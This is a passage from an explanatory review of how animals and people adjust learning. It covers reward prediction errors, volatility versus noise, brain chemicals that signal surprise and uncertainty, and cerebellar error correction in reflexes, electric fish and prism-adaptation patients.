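The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a lever has produced a reward on 80% of presses, so V = 0.8, and the next press produces none. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. With α = 0.5, it falls to 0.4.

If the probability of reward drops permanently from 0.8 to 0.2, each trial removes on average a fraction α of the remaining gap between the estimate and 0.2. After n trials, the average estimate is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − α)ⁿ.

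| Trials since the change | Average estimate, α = 0.1 | Average estimate, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation once settled | 0.09 | 0.23 |

If the other lever gives a reward half the time, the learner should switch when its estimate for the current lever falls below 0.5. The slow learner takes about seven trials to reach that point and the fast learner about one.

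The fast learner's speed also makes its estimate unsteady. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, so the estimate keeps jumping even when the probability of reward, p, stays the same. Its standard deviation settles at √[p(1 − p) × α/(2 − α)]. For the fast learner this is 0.23, which is larger than the true value of 0.2. Before the change, when the lever was still good, a single unrewarded press would often have been enough to make this learner switch to the worse lever.

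The best learning rate therefore depends on how often the odds change and how noisy the outcomes are. α should be high when the odds change often, because old outcomes soon become misleading, and low when the odds are steady and the outcomes are merely noisy, because each outcome then carries little information. A learner that doesn't know whether the odds are changing has to work this out from the same outcomes.

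### Telling change from bad luck

In the first experiment in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. Each rectangle showed how many points it would earn if correct, so the less likely colour was sometimes the better choice. In the stable phase, blue was correct on 75% of 120 trials. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the volatile phase first.

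People had a higher learning rate in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. Behrens and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian program that uses the outcomes to estimate the current probabilities and how fast they tend to change. After 120 stable trials, the program estimated the probability of blue at about 75% and gave a low probability to any change. Fifteen trials after the true probability dropped to 20%, it gave substantial probability to both a run of bad luck and a real change. After another 25 trials, its estimate had settled at the new value, and it gave further changes a higher probability than before, so it would react faster to the next one.

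This program predicted people's choices better than the simple update rule did, even though Behrens and colleagues fitted the rule's learning rate to each person and did not fit the program to anyone. This is good evidence that people adjust how much they learn, but weaker evidence that they do so by estimating volatility, the speed at which the odds change.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, explain why. If a learner knows how volatile and how noisy its world is, the best learning rate in a standard model is

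α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the learner's present uncertainty, v the volatility and s the noise, each expressed as a variance. Volatility raises the learning rate and noise lowers it. Once w has settled, only the ratio of v to s matters. The formula gives a learning rate of 0.5 when v is half of s, and 0.1 when v is a ninetieth of s.

Volatility and noise both make outcomes harder to predict. Suppose that an option gives 20, 22, 25, 60, 63 and 61 points on successive trials. Its value has probably jumped. If it gives the same amounts in the order 20, 60, 25, 63, 22, 61, its value has more likely stayed near 40 with a lot of noise. The amounts vary equally in both cases, so the learner can only use their order to distinguish volatility from noise. Successive outcomes resemble each other more when volatility is high and noise is low.

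A learner that underestimates noise will therefore mistake random outcomes for real changes, and one that underestimates volatility will dismiss real changes as chance. Experimenters who vary only volatility, as Behrens and colleagues did, can make a similar mistake. If they find that anxious people learn unusually fast, they may consider them oversensitive to change when the anxious people actually fail to recognise noise.

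Two recent studies varied volatility and noise separately and reached different conclusions. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, had 70 people choose between shapes that could win or lose them money. Their learning rates rose with volatility, as they should. Noise had no consistent effect, and when volatility was low, more noise made people learn faster rather than slower. Pulcu and Browning reproduced this pattern by making a Bayesian program's estimates of volatility and noise coarser, but not by removing either estimate. They concluded that people do try to estimate noise, but do so imprecisely and often mistake it for change.

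Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested 2,532 people online. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement was the volatility, and the wind that blew the bags off course was the noise. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger.

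The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Fang and Piray told people about the bird and the wind, so they knew there were two causes to separate. Pulcu and Browning deliberately made volatile and noisy blocks cover a similar range of amounts, so people could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes. People seem able to make the distinction when they know to look for it, but rather bad at it otherwise.

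Participants also varied widely around the average. Fang and Piray classed 349 of them as blind to noise, because strong wind made them learn faster, and 315 as blind to volatility. Another 526 responded clearly and correctly to both noise and volatility, while more than half of the sample fell into none of these groups. Those blind to noise scored relatively higher on anxiety and depression, and those blind to volatility on gambling and similar problems. Piray and Daw's theory predicts this pattern, but the differences were small, and for anxiety and depression the overall comparison of the three groups was not statistically significant.

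### Chemical signals for surprise and doubt

The update rule needs a prediction error and a learning rate, and neuroscientists have looked for signals of both among the chemicals that small groups of cells release across large parts of the brain. Dopamine is the best-established case. Since the 1990s, recordings have shown that many dopamine cells in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse.

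These cells also respond to cues that announce a reward, which the simple rule doesn't explain. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) gives the usual extension, in which the error is r + γV(next) − V(now). V(next) is the value expected from the next moment on, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ = 1 and a tone is followed by food 80% of the time, an unexpected tone raises the animal's expectation from about 0 to 0.8, so the error is +0.8 before any food arrives. The error is then +0.2 if food follows and −0.8 if it doesn't.

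Dopamine seems to matter most at the start of a reversal. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* (2025) describes mice that had learned to turn left in a maze for food. When the food moved to the right, the experimenters used light to silence dopamine cells on one side of the brain. During the first reversal session, these mice chose the right arm less often than controls. They were as likely as controls to leave the old arm after a failure, but less likely to stay with the new one after a success. In later sessions they learned as well as controls even with the cells silenced, so the problem was probably not just difficulty turning right.

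On this account, dopamine supplies the error, and something else has to set the learning rate. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue, while noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the situation itself seems to have changed. Someone who knows that the weather forecast is sometimes wrong has little reason to distrust it after one mistake. If it starts failing far more often than usual, it makes sense to look for another source.

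Under the theory, a learner should assume that the situation has changed when N > A / (0.5 + A), where A is the estimated chance that the cue is wrong and N is the learner's doubt about whether it is still following the right cue. If the cue fails 1% of the time, a doubt of about 2% is enough. If it fails 30% of the time, the doubt has to exceed 37.5%. The same surprise can therefore be enough to assume a change when cues are reliable but not when they are unreliable.

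Drug studies support parts of this. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, makes animals rely less on a cue about where a target will appear, while scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, makes them rely on it more. Rats given idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline, noticed sooner when the useful cues in a maze changed from spatial to visual ones. Yu and Dayan warn that the drug does not make rats better learners in general, because an animal too ready to suspect change will do worse when nothing has changed. In people, a 2016 drug study by Marshall and colleagues (abstract in Neuroscience News, *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*) pointed to similarly separate roles for these chemicals, with dopamine helping people turn their estimates into fast responses.

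More recent experiments confirm that noradrenaline is involved but suggest the division is less clear. Most of the brain's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. According to *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (2026), cells in its upper part that project to the cortex became active when mice switched choices, which fits the theory. But they also responded to reward prediction errors, a signal usually associated with dopamine. Cells in the lower part had higher background activity when mice ignored cues that a reward might be available. The brain's noradrenaline level may therefore not have a single meaning.

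*GluN2A Enables Noradrenergic Control of Prefrontal Oscillations and Cognitive Flexibility* (2026) adds causal evidence. Exciting and inhibiting the fibres from the locus coeruleus to the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, influenced reversal learning in both directions. In *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning driven by negative prediction error* (2025), Brink, Lui and Corbit suppressed the locus coeruleus with a drug and concluded that this impairs learning from disappointing outcomes. Yet when two cues no longer predicted food, the treated animals stopped responding to them as quickly as normal, so noradrenaline can't be necessary for every response to a lost reward.

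There is less evidence on serotonin. In *Cognitive Inflexibility After Prefrontal Serotonin Depletion* (2004), Clarke and colleagues found that marmosets with little serotonin in the prefrontal cortex kept choosing the object that had been rewarded before a reversal. In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (2022), Grossman, Bari and Cohen recorded from serotonin cells in mice and found that the activity of many of them tracked how uncertain the rewards were. Inhibiting the cells interfered with how the mice adjusted their learning rate. This role is quite similar to the one Yu and Dayan gave to the other two chemicals, and it isn't clear how the roles of the three differ.

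### Where the cortex drops an old belief

Behrens and colleagues also scanned 18 people during a shorter version of their task. When participants saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the volatility estimated by the Bayesian program. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for ten other explanations, including errors, reaction time and the size of the reward. People with a stronger effect had higher learning rates, and the strength of the effect accounted for about 27% of the variation in those rates. Macaques with damage to this region used only the most recent outcome to guide each choice, which gives some support for a causal role.

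Piray and Daw's objection also applies to the scans. The task did not vary noise separately, so the signal could reflect volatility, general uncertainty or the learning rate itself.

The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, seems to detect when a rule no longer holds. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) describes work by Tsai and colleagues in which a cue indicated to the animal whether a reward was coming. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex produced an error signal about the context, which influenced the area of cortex that processes touch. Tsai and colleagues interpret this signal as a loss of confidence.

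Karlsson and colleagues looked for the moment when an animal abandons a belief. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), where they worked, described the experiment in 2012. In each trial, a rat heard one of two tones, which signaled whether to pull the left or right handle. Correct pulls often earned food on one side but rarely on the other. The rats soon stopped pulling the handle on the poorly rewarded side and restarted the trial whenever they heard its tone. When the experimenters swapped the odds, the rats continued as before for a while, then suddenly began to try both sides.

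At that point, activity changed abruptly in most of the cells recorded in the medial prefrontal cortex. It remained more variable while the rats explored, and settled again as they came to prefer the better side. Because rewards were uncertain throughout, the rats could not have learned from a single missed reward that the odds had changed, so it is less likely that the cells were only responding to an event. The timing fits Gallistel's view that animals detect a change and then start afresh.

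The prefrontal cells might be reacting to a change of mind that began elsewhere, so the finding does not show that the prefrontal cortex makes the decision. Karlsson's colleague Alla Karpova suspected that noradrenaline triggers the reset. Later work on fibres from the locus coeruleus makes that more plausible, but it changed how well animals learned a reversal, which is not the same as producing the reset on demand.

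### Mice that learn a maze in an hour

Laboratory mice often need weeks and thousands of trials to learn a simple choice between two options, but they learn much faster in a task that suits them. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the mouse alone for a night. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. The shortest route from the entrance to the water required six correct decisions in a row, each among three options.

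All ten thirsty mice found the water within about half an hour. Their wrong turns on the way to it then fell by nearly two-thirds for every ten rewards. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips to the water port took the perfect route. To check that the mice weren't following a scent trail, the researchers rotated the maze 180° after several hours. Three of four mice still went to the correct port on their first visit, and the fourth went there after one wrong visit.

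At least five of the ten mice also improved in sudden jumps. One found the water port after 75 seconds, but didn't start collecting water five times as often until 23 minutes. At about 35 minutes it became five times as likely to take long direct routes to the port from distant parts of the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues call these jumps moments of insight. The term overstates what they found, which was a change in rates whose timing they could fix only to within about 200 seconds, but the jumps are hard to reconcile with a fixed small learning rate.

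The mice had an advantage over the slow learner in the worked example because they could learn the layout before they knew where the reward was. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments in a three-dimensional labyrinth. Its computer models suggest that mice do much of their learning while exploring, before the first reward.

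Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that lack both the neocortex and the hippocampus, the structures that most theories of rapid learning rely on. These mice still learned the route, generalised to similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. Their main weakness was inefficient exploration, which delayed their learning. Their ability to learn without a neocortex is a serious problem for any claim that quick adaptation requires the prefrontal cortex. But the mutants developed without these structures, so other parts of their brains may have taken on functions that those parts don't have in normal mice.

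Mice may also form something like learning sets for mazes. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026), eight mice learned four mazes one after another. In the first three, they completed more trials per session as they gained experience, while in the fourth they completed trials at a high rate from the start. They still took unnecessary steps at first in each maze, so they probably carried over a general familiarity with the task more than a way to learn each layout faster.

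*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence that mice can learn an abstract structure. Mice searched a three-by-three grid for four rewards that always came in the same order, A, B, C, D, and then A again. Each new task changed the places of the rewards but kept the loop. The mice improved much faster on their last five tasks than on their first five. Experienced mice also headed straight from D back to A after finding all four places for the first time. Trial and error can't explain this, because they had never earned a reward for that step in the new layout.

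El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in the medial prefrontal cortex whose activity tracked how far the mouse had got in the sequence, wherever the goals were. Such cells could let a mouse fit new places into a familiar order after seeing each only once. Zheng's mutant mice did not have to keep track of a repeating sequence of goals in the labyrinth, so their success there doesn't show that a mouse could make this inference without its neocortex.

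## The cerebellum as a corrector of movement errors (1969 to 2026)

A missed reach shows how to change the next attempt, which a missing reward does not. Much of the automatic part of this correction depends on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, beneath the cerebral hemispheres. In 1969 the British theorist David Marr proposed how the cerebellum's unusually regular wiring could allow it to learn, and the American engineer James Albus published a similar theory in 1971. Later evidence strongly supports learning from errors in the cerebellum, but researchers still disagree about which synapses change.

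### The circuit

The cerebellum has 60 to 70% of the brain's neurons. Mitoma, Buffo and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus Paper. Cerebellar Reserve*, put the count at up to 70 billion granule cells, which are tiny, and about 25 million Purkinje cells, which are much larger. Signals pass through the circuit in this order:

1. Mossy fibres bring in information about the senses, the situation and the movements under way. They excite granule cells in the cerebellar cortex, the folded outer layer. They also excite the cerebellar nuclei, clusters of cells deep inside.
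2. Each granule cell sends a thin fibre towards the surface, where it splits in two and runs sideways. This stretch is called a parallel fibre.
3. Parallel fibres excite the Purkinje cells they cross. According to *Morphological and Functional Principles Governing the Plasticity Reserve in the Cerebellum*, one Purkinje cell receives input from more than 100,000 of them.
4. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex, and they inhibit the nuclei. As *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* points out, the nuclei therefore combine a direct and a processed version of the same input, with opposite signs.
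5. The nuclei excite the brain's movement systems, including the motor cortex. When Purkinje cells fire less, the nuclei are freer to act.

A second input comes from the inferior olive, a group of cells in the brainstem. Each Purkinje cell receives just one axon from the olive, called a climbing fibre, which winds around the cell's branches and makes many contacts. When the climbing fibre fires, the Purkinje cell produces a distinctive burst called a complex spike. Complex spikes occur only about once a second, far less often than the cell's simple spikes. An input that fires so rarely can't do much to steer a movement from moment to moment, but it could signal an error.

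### A learning rule for one synapse

When a climbing fibre fires after an inaccurate movement, the parallel fibres that were active just before probably helped to produce the error. If their synapses onto the Purkinje cell weaken, the cell will fire less in the same situation next time, and the movement will be different.

Marr had expected the synapses to strengthen, and it was Albus who proposed that they weaken. In the early 1980s the Japanese physiologist Masao Ito and his colleagues found such weakening in experiments. It is known as long-term depression, and the whole account as the Marr–Albus–Ito theory. A modern version of the rule is

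Δwᵢ = −η × xᵢ × (c − c₀)

Here wᵢ is the strength of the synapse from parallel fibre i, xᵢ is how active that fibre was shortly before, c is the climbing fibre's firing rate, c₀ is its usual background rate, and η is a small constant. Recently active synapses weaken when the climbing fibre fires more than usual and strengthen when it fires less. A synapse whose fibre was silent doesn't change, because xᵢ is zero. The rule is local, so a synapse needs no information about the other 100,000.

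*Gating by Memory* summarises how this works in real tissue. Lasting depression usually takes tens or hundreds of pairings, and parallel-fibre activity without a climbing-fibre signal reverses it. The same pairings strengthen the parallel fibres' synapses onto stellate cells, which inhibit Purkinje cells, so this change also makes the Purkinje cell quieter. The number of pairings makes it hard to explain fast adaptation this way, because people wearing prisms lose most of their error within about ten reaches. Small changes at very many synapses might add up to a visible correction sooner, but something else may produce the first few corrections.

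### A reflex that can be recalibrated

Ito suggested testing the theory on the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps your gaze steady when your head turns. Balance organs in the inner ear detect the turn, and the eyes rotate the opposite way at nearly the same speed. The reflex works in total darkness, so it can't depend on seeing the result. Some slower process must calibrate it to keep it accurate.

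Experimenters measure the gain of the vestibulo-ocular reflex by dividing eye speed by head speed during a turn in the dark. Magnifying spectacles require a higher gain. If they double the size of everything, a head turn of 20° per second sweeps the scene past at 40° per second. The eyes at first turn at only 20° per second, so the image slips across the retina at 20° per second. On the Marr–Albus–Ito account, this slip makes climbing fibres fire, which weakens the influence on Purkinje cells of the parallel fibres that signal the head turn. The Purkinje cells then inhibit the brainstem less during the turn, and the eyes move faster.

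If each turn removed a fifth of the slip, the eyes would reach 24° per second on the second turn, 27.2 on the third and about 38 after ten corrections. Real reflexes change far more slowly. When the spectacles come off, the eyes turn too fast and the image slips the other way. This aftereffect reverses the learning. Minifying spectacles lower the gain, and spectacles that swap left and right require the eyes to turn in the same direction as the head.

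Blazquez, Hirata and colleagues note in *Cerebellar Signatures of Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex Motor Learning* that animals cannot learn a new gain for the reflex without the cerebellum. In a 2026 study, *Purkinje cell intrinsic activity shapes cerebellar development and function*, normal mice learned to reverse the direction of the reflex over five days of training. Mice with a genetic change that made their Purkinje cells less active started with a normal reflex but failed to alter it. The reduced activity also affected how the cerebellum developed, so the result does not show whether the mice failed because their Purkinje cells were less active during training or because the circuit had grown abnormally.

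### Cortex or brainstem

Both sides of the dispute over this memory accept that after a monkey's gain has risen, its Purkinje cells respond less when the head turns towards their side in the dark. On the Marr–Albus–Ito account, the cells respond less because their inputs from the balance organs have weakened.

Frederick Miles and Stephen Lisberger came to doubt this after a different test, in which a monkey watches a target that moves exactly with its head. The monkey must cancel the reflex to keep its eyes still in their sockets. After learning, Purkinje cells fired more in this test, although the head movement was the same as in the dark. Miles and Lisberger inferred that the inputs from the balance organs had become stronger, the opposite of what the classic theory requires. They proposed that the main memory was in the brainstem. Purkinje cells seem to receive a copy of the commands sent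 to the eyes, and if the brainstem sent larger commands after learning, that copy could explain why the cells fired less in the dark.

In *Computational Analysis Suggests a New Hypothesis for Motor Learning*, Lisberger and Sejnowski (1992) concluded from a neural network model that motor learning requires changes in both the cerebellum and the brainstem. Researchers continued to disagree about the direction of the change in the cerebellum for another three decades.

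Payne, Raymond and colleagues (2024), in *Interactions between circuit architecture and plasticity in a closed-loop cerebellar system*, show why recordings alone could not settle it. They built a series of models that differed in how strongly the copied eye commands feed back to Purkinje cells, from not at all (0) to very strongly (1). Every model fitted the monkey data, which before learning included 25 combinations of head and target movement. In simplified form, the models obey

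ΔP = Δv + f × ΔE

where ΔP is the change in Purkinje firing during a head turn in the dark, Δv is the change in input from the balance organs, f is the strength of the feedback and ΔE is the change in eye speed. ΔE is negative, since the eyes turn faster in the direction opposite to the head. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that ΔP is −0.4 and ΔE is −1. With no feedback, Δv must be −0.4, so the input has weakened. With f = 1, Δv must be +0.6, so it has strengthened. The sign changes at f = 0.4, which is also about where it changed in the fitted models.

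The models without feedback also reproduced the increase in firing that had persuaded Miles and Lisberger. When the reflex is stronger, the monkey has to use vision to suppress it more strongly to hold its eyes still. This visual signal reaches the Purkinje cells and more than makes up for their weakened input from the balance organs.

To choose between the models, Payne and colleagues used an older experiment in which brief electrical pulses to the Purkinje cell layer moved a monkey's eyes. Strong feedback would have kept the eyes moving after the pulses stopped, but the movement died away quickly. The feedback is therefore probably weak, which supports the model that combines depression in the cerebellar cortex with a strengthened pathway in the brainstem.

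This is the most convincing resolution so far, though it depends on some assumptions. The recordings made after learning cover only slow head movements. The main argument also relies on the feedback staying constant during learning, but Blazquez and colleagues found that Purkinje cells change their response to eye position too.

A second site may be useful because error signals arrive late. According to *Synaptic Plasticity in Medial Vestibular Nucleus Neurons*, information about retinal slip takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the cerebellum, yet the reflex is accurate for head movements of up to 25 cycles per second. At 5 cycles per second, the head has reversed direction by the time the error arrives, so a rule that weakened whichever fibres were active at that moment would weaken the wrong ones. A rule that weakened the fibres active 100 milliseconds earlier could avoid this, but only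 if its timing were precise. The cerebellar cortex can learn more easily from slower head movements, and a change in the brainstem could apply that learning to fast movements as well. Experiments in mice also suggest that the memory starts in the cerebellum and moves to the brainstem over several days.

### Fish that cancel their own signals

Some of the clearest evidence for this kind of learning comes from African electric fish called mormyrids. They find prey by sensing the weak electric fields that all water animals give off. They also produce much stronger electric pulses, and each pulse disturbs their electric sensors for about 100 milliseconds. If the fish shut off these sensors after every pulse, they would be unable to detect prey much of the time.

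*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how Curtis Bell discovered the fish's solution. He gave a fish a drug that silenced its electric organ, while its brain kept sending the command for each pulse. Bell delivered an artificial pulse with each command. Cells in the first brain area to process the signal responded strongly at first, but over several minutes the response nearly disappeared. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the cells responded to the command alone, with an upside-down version of their original response that faded over time.

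The cells had learned to subtract the predicted sensation from the actual one, and they kept subtracting it after the sensation was gone. Similarly, people who have just taken off prism glasses miss to the side opposite their first errors with the glasses on.

The area involved looks like a small cerebellum, with parallel fibres that carry information about the command to cells resembling Purkinje cells. It has no climbing fibres. Instead, the cells themselves produce a broad spike. A parallel-fibre input that arrives before a broad spike becomes weaker, and one that arrives after it becomes stronger. The parallel fibres fire at a range of delays after the command, so the cells can learn to predict the whole disturbance. *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* found that predictions learned at low pulse rates still worked when the rate suddenly rose, as it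 does when a resting fish starts to hunt.

Fukutomi and Carlson report similar cancellation in other animals. Cells in a cerebellum-like part of the mouse's hearing system come to respond less to sounds that regularly accompany the animal's licking. The closest parallel in the cerebellum itself is in monkeys, where some cells in one of the cerebellar nuclei respond mainly to head movements that the monkey didn't expect. When experimenters added a load to the head, these cells at first responded to the monkey's own movements as if they were unexpected, then gradually responded less as the monkey adapted.

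### Patients who throw and reach through prisms

Researchers can't record from single synapses in people, but strokes sometimes damage one part of the cerebellar system and spare the rest. In *Throwing while looking through prisms. I. Focal olivocerebellar lesions impair adaptation* (1996), Martin, Keating and colleagues asked healthy people and patients to throw balls of clay at a target while wearing prisms. A throw can't be corrected once the ball has left the hand, so any improvement has to come from earlier throws.

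Healthy people first threw where the prisms made them look, and then adapted. Patients adapted poorly or not at all if their whole cerebellum had shrunk, if their inferior olive was diseased, or if a stroke had damaged the routes by which climbing fibres or mossy fibres enter the cerebellum. Most patients with strokes in the territory of the posterior inferior cerebellar artery, which supplies the lower part of the cerebellum, had little or no ataxia (the clumsiness typical of cerebellar damage), yet they usually failed to adapt. Patients with damage in the territory of the superior cerebellar artery usually moved clumsily but adapted normally. Poor coordination therefore can't fully explain why patients fail to adapt.

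The anatomical boundary is less clear than this suggests. *Choosing Sides* describes a patient with a stroke in the territory of the left superior cerebellar artery who adapted to prisms that shifted the view right but not to prisms that shifted it left, whichever hand they used.

In *Cerebellar involvement in motor but not sensory adaptation*, Block and Bastian (2012) used the same throwing task with 12 patients whose cerebellum had shrunk on both sides and 12 healthy people of similar age. Everyone threw at a target 1.83 metres away, 15 times without prisms, 40 times with prisms that shifted the view about 17° to the right, and 15 more times without. Over the first five throws after the prisms came off, healthy people missed by an average of 21.1 cm to the left, and patients by 8.1 cm.

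The patients' results varied widely around their average. Four had aftereffects of 20 to 25 cm, as large as the healthy average. Another five had practically none, or erred in the wrong direction, and all five had fairly severe ataxia. Diseases that affect the whole cerebellum may impair learning and coordination together, so the strokes studied by Martin and colleagues are more useful for distinguishing the two impairments.

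Hashimoto, Honda and colleagues (2015) ran a larger test, using reaching, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Human Cerebellum-Dependent Motor Learning through Prism Adaptation*. They compared 62 patients under 70 with 21 healthy people. Each person touched targets on a screen 50 times normally, 100 times with prisms that shifted the view 25° to the right, and 50 times after taking the prisms off. Goggles blocked the view during each reach and cleared for a tenth of a second after the touch. One healthy woman of 51, whose full results the paper shows, was hitting the target after 30 to 40 reaches with prisms. The healthy group had a median time constant of 5 reaches, meaning that about 63% of the error that practice could remove was gone by then.

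Hashimoto and colleagues summarised each person's results by multiplying three proportions: hits in the last ten reaches with prisms, misses in the first five reaches after removing them, and hits in the last ten reaches of the session. One patient scored 1/10 × 1/5 × 6/10 = 0.012. Healthy people averaged 0.867 and patients averaged 0.227, with almost no overlap between the groups.

Patients could score low on an index based on hits and misses just because their hands are unsteady. There is some evidence against this. The score was unrelated to how scattered a patient's reaches were before the prisms went on, and some patients with quite steady reaches scored close to zero.

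The groups differed much less clearly in how fast they first improved. The patients' median time constant was 11.3 reaches, which was not statistically significantly different from the healthy group's. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum contributes more to the later, automatic phase of adaptation than to the early one, when people can correct deliberately. Brain imaging doesn't fit this neatly. *Neural Mechanisms of Prism Adaptation* (Boukrina and Chen, 2021) pooled four studies of 50 healthy people who adapted to prisms in a scanner, and found an area of the right cerebellum that was active throughout but more so early on. It may have been responding to the errors, which are largest at the start.

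### What patients can still learn

Block and Bastian also tested whether patients could adjust the felt position of a hand, which Charles Harris had considered the core of prism adaptation. People reached with one hand to the unseen fingertip of the other. A white square marked the fingertip at first, but over 84 reaches the square gradually moved to 70 mm beyond it. People got no feedback on their accuracy, so they had no reaching errors to learn from.

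The felt position of the target hand shifted towards the square by 14.6 mm in patients and 13 mm in healthy people. In another version of the task, people were shown where some of their reaches had landed. Their reaches to the unseen fingertip shifted by only 16.1 mm in patients, compared with 28 mm in healthy people. The cerebellum seems necessary for learning from movement errors, but not for bringing sight and touch back into agreement. The first version had seven people per group, so it could have missed a modest impairment.

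Patients with cerebellar damage can also use a strategy to counter a rotated cursor. Healthy people who are given one hit the target at once, but then drift away from it as automatic recalibration adds a second correction. Patients given the same strategy stay on target and have no aftereffect, according to Popa and Ebner (2019), in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*. They are worse than healthy people at finding a strategy on their own, which suggests that the cerebellum also contributes to deliberate learning.

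Popa and Ebner favour the view that the cerebellum contains a forward model. Briefly disrupting the cerebellum with a magnetic pulse causes reaching errors consistent with it normally predicting the arm's state about 130 milliseconds ahead. *A triple distinction of cerebellar function for oculomotor learning and fatigue compensation* (Masselink, Cheviet and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this view. Eight patients and eight healthy people made rapid eye movements to a target that jumped 6° while their eyes were moving. The patients adjusted their eye movements less than the healthy group did, but their judgements of where a flash had appeared implied that their brains correctly estimated how far their eyes had moved. The forward model seemed intact, while the conversion of a goal into a command did not adapt properly. The study was small and tested only eye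 movements, so arm movements may work differently.

All of these patients may also have had time to compensate. Mitoma and colleagues cite two men with gunshot wounds to the cerebellum, described in 1917, who walked steadily after 58 and 71 days even though one wound was much larger than the other. A patient's abilities years into a disease are therefore an uncertain guide to what the cerebellum does in a healthy person.

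### Is the climbing-fibre signal an error?

In the original theory, a climbing fibre works much like an alarm that is either on or off. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* (2026), which builds a classification program from a modified version of the circuit, points out that such a signal can indicate that a response was wrong but not how it was wrong.

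*Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) argues that a climbing fibre can signal how large an error is. Purkinje cells also form microzones, groups whose climbing fibres tend to fire together. If a larger error makes more of those fibres fire, the group can represent the error's size even when a single fibre can't. Different groups can represent errors in different directions.

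Purkinje cells may also carry error information in their ordinary simple spikes. Popa and Ebner describe monkeys that used a hand to follow a target moving unpredictably. In about 70% of Purkinje cells, the firing rate was correlated with the hand's motion both before and after the motion occurred. In the example they show, the second pattern was the reverse of the first. They interpret the first as a prediction and the second as feedback, and the difference between them would be a sensory prediction error. This is plausible, but the recordings show only a correlation, not what the rest of the brain does with these signals.

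Climbing fibres respond to more than the latest mistake. *Learning from the past* (2018) found traces of earlier errors in their activity. In tasks where animals learn which action earns a reward, climbing fibres can signal expected, unexpected or missing rewards, according to *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (2026). In this respect they seem more like the dopamine cells involved in reward learning than Marr or Albus would have expected.

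In *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026), two macaques learned which hand to use to release a bar when they saw an unfamiliar picture. Complex spikes became less frequent as the monkeys learned, but this is weak evidence that the spikes have a role other than signaling errors, because an error signal should also decline with learning. Their timing is better evidence, since they followed the appearance of the picture, when the monkey had not yet made a mistake.

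### More than one kind of synapse

Otis, Mathews and colleagues (2012), in *How do climbing fibers teach?*, accept that climbing fibres can drive learning, but point to a widespread view that several forms of plasticity contribute. By 2026 this was the standard position. *The cerebro-cerebellar system* (2026) describes depression and strengthening at the parallel-fibre synapse as complementary processes, which allows the cerebellum to undo what it has learned. It also lists plastic synapses elsewhere in the circuit, including those between mossy fibres and granule cells. As a result, theorists have taken different approaches. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025), for instance, treats the whole circuit as learning from reward.

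Two experiments in mice from 2025 further complicate the account of climbing fibres' role. *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* found that climbing fibres matter only during a particular phase of learning to follow a moving scene with the eyes. Silbaugh, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebellar climbing fibers impact experience-dependent plasticity in the mouse primary somatosensory cortex*, found that they also affect plasticity outside the cerebellum, in the area of cortex that processes touch.

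*Beyond synaptic plasticity* (2026), the most sceptical recent account, notes that experiments have given only mixed support to the idea that long-term depression is the basis of motor learning. It proposes that in walking, plasticity at the parallel-fibre synapse only turns the output of each small network up or down, while fixed wiring does most of the computation. Such an adjustment could keep an animal's gait accurate as its legs grow. Recalibrating the vestibulo-ocular reflex also mostly involves turning a response up or down, so the proposal fits the evidence from that reflex more easily than the evidence from the fish, whose cells learn the detailed shape of a signal.

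## Fast and slow learning under altered forces and feedback (1994 to 2010)

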